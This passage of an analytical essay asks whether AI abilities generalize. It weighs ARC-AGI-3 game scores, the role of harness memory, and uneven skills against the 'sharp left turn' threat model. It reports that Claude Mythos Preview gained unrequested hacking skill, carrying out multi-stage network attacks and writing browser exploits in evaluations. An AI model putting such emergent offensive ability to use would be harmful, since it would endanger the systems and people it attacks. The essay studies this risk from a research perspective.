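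Experiments that change one subject at a time can separate the two explanations. When Yang and colleagues trained on logic alone, the puzzle score barely changed. So scores can be strongly correlated across finished models even if transfer within each model is weak. The correlations could also reflect a shared method, since pre-training improves everything at once and might do so through general reasoning as well as through separate facts.

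### New games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, checked that people can solve every game. When it released the games in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September scores for Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can see and remember.

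The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when the record gets too long. It contains no hints about the games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work the game out again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it could no longer see its oldest moves either. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as much output. This was a small capability overhang, because the model could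 already learn the games but kept forgetting what it had learned.

Memory mattered even more than reasoning effort for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score on the standard harness at full effort. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, as it had done itself, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

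Even on the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so better memory settings can't explain most of the gain. ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step change. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. It also invented its own shorthand for each game to keep track of objects, rules and plans. Astra worked out unfamiliar rules and used them to plan, which resembles the general method Soares has in mind, at least within simple games.

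Progress between March and September was fast but not a single leap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in July, about halfway to Astra's score on the standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the Strands harness, but it ran that test itself and has a product to promote. If the result is sound, a model from July already had nearly all the ability the games require, and much of the apparent jump came from giving models a better way to use it.

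ARC Prize also noticed that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Scores on each game therefore tend to be either very low or high, so gradual improvement at working out rules could raise the total score steeply.

It is harder to tell how much of Astra's score came from targeted practice. ARC Prize published 25 demonstration games, and a company could train on them or generate thousands more like them. ARC Prize tested Astra on hidden games, which rules out simple memorization, but it does not say in its analysis whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar ones. If OpenAI did, Astra learned a method about as broad as its training, like the small networks that learned to label unfamiliar collections of pictures. If Astra had no such practice, its score is much better evidence that capabilities generalize far.

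The games are also narrow. Unlike most real work, each has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Mythos Preview and hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The sharp left turn claim is about this kind of transfer, in which a dangerous ability appears without anyone aiming for it.

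However, the skills involved were closely related. Someone who can find and fix faults in a program already knows much of what it takes to exploit them. Code and discussions of code also contain a lot about security, so a model can learn about hacking from them without being given hacking exercises. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's account of the training.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' exercises. The institute described the model as a step up, but in a field where AI was already improving rapidly. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in a second round of tests in May, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated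 attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The new tests also showed that improvements can occur within a version of a model, not only when a company releases a new one.

Epoch AI compared results from about fifteen cyber tests. It distinguishes finding a weakness from developing an exploit, meaning a way to take advantage of the weakness, and an attacker needs to do both. Epoch AI calls Anthropic's Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model wrote working exploits for four separate faults in the Firefox browser. The earlier Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

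On the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend. The two findings are compatible because the index combines many tests. If 20 tests had equal weight and a model gained 40 points on only one, its average would rise by 2 points. A steady general improvement could also produce a jump in successful exploits, because an exploit usually works only if every step does. The index may also have understated the model's capabilities, because few available tests were hard enough to challenge it.

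Mythos Preview also improved on Opus 4.6 in mathematics and programming. Adaptive Security, which sells security services, lists a score of 97.6% for Mythos Preview on the problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, against 42.3% for Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench, a programming test, the scores were 93.9% and 80.8%. Mathematics, programming and hacking improved together, as they would if a single improvement in reasoning caused all three gains. But Anthropic trains its models directly in programming and reasoning, so the mathematics and programming scores show little about transfer. Hacking is more informative because Anthropic says it was not a training target.

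The result supports a modest version of claim 1. Training in one set of skills can produce a dangerous ability in a related field, and developers may discover how strong that ability is only when they test for it. The result does not show that the same training would make a model good at bioengineering, where much less of the knowledge is in code.

### Why ability is still uneven

The leading models still have surprising gaps. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet the model scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can play. Much of the shortfall came from the harness, but even with OpenAI's settings the model scored 38.3% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for an average human tester. Astra then did far better at the games but solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems on its first attempts.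 AI research agents that could do all the engineering still produced results that experts rejected.

Training a model on a new subject can also make it worse at an old one. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on mathematics and then on science scored 41% in science, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25%. If the models had learned a single general method, the order should have mattered much less.

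Transfer is also difficult to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and used them to forecast the next 150. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. Developers who train mainly in one subject may therefore be able to forecast progress in that subject but not reliably in others.

A defender of the sharp left turn can say that uneven abilities are normal before the turn, and that people have them too, since a chess grandmaster may be a terrible cook. But the grandmaster could learn to cook in a few months with modest instruction, while the logic-trained model in Yang and colleagues' experiment was still bad at puzzles and would have needed puzzle training to improve. Astra learned the rules of each new game while playing it, which suggests that the leading models may be getting closer to the grandmaster's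 ability to pick up new skills.

The gaps that researchers report also depend on which tasks they test. ARC Prize designs each new test around something people can do and AI cannot, so its tests will show unevenness as long as any such task remains. How a gap closed is more informative. If scores on the games rose because OpenAI trained its models on thousands of similar games, the next unfamiliar kind of task should be hard again. If they rose because reasoning and memory improved generally, models should already do better on tasks that nobody has yet turned into a test. Companies could help settle this by publishing which kinds of tasks they trained on.
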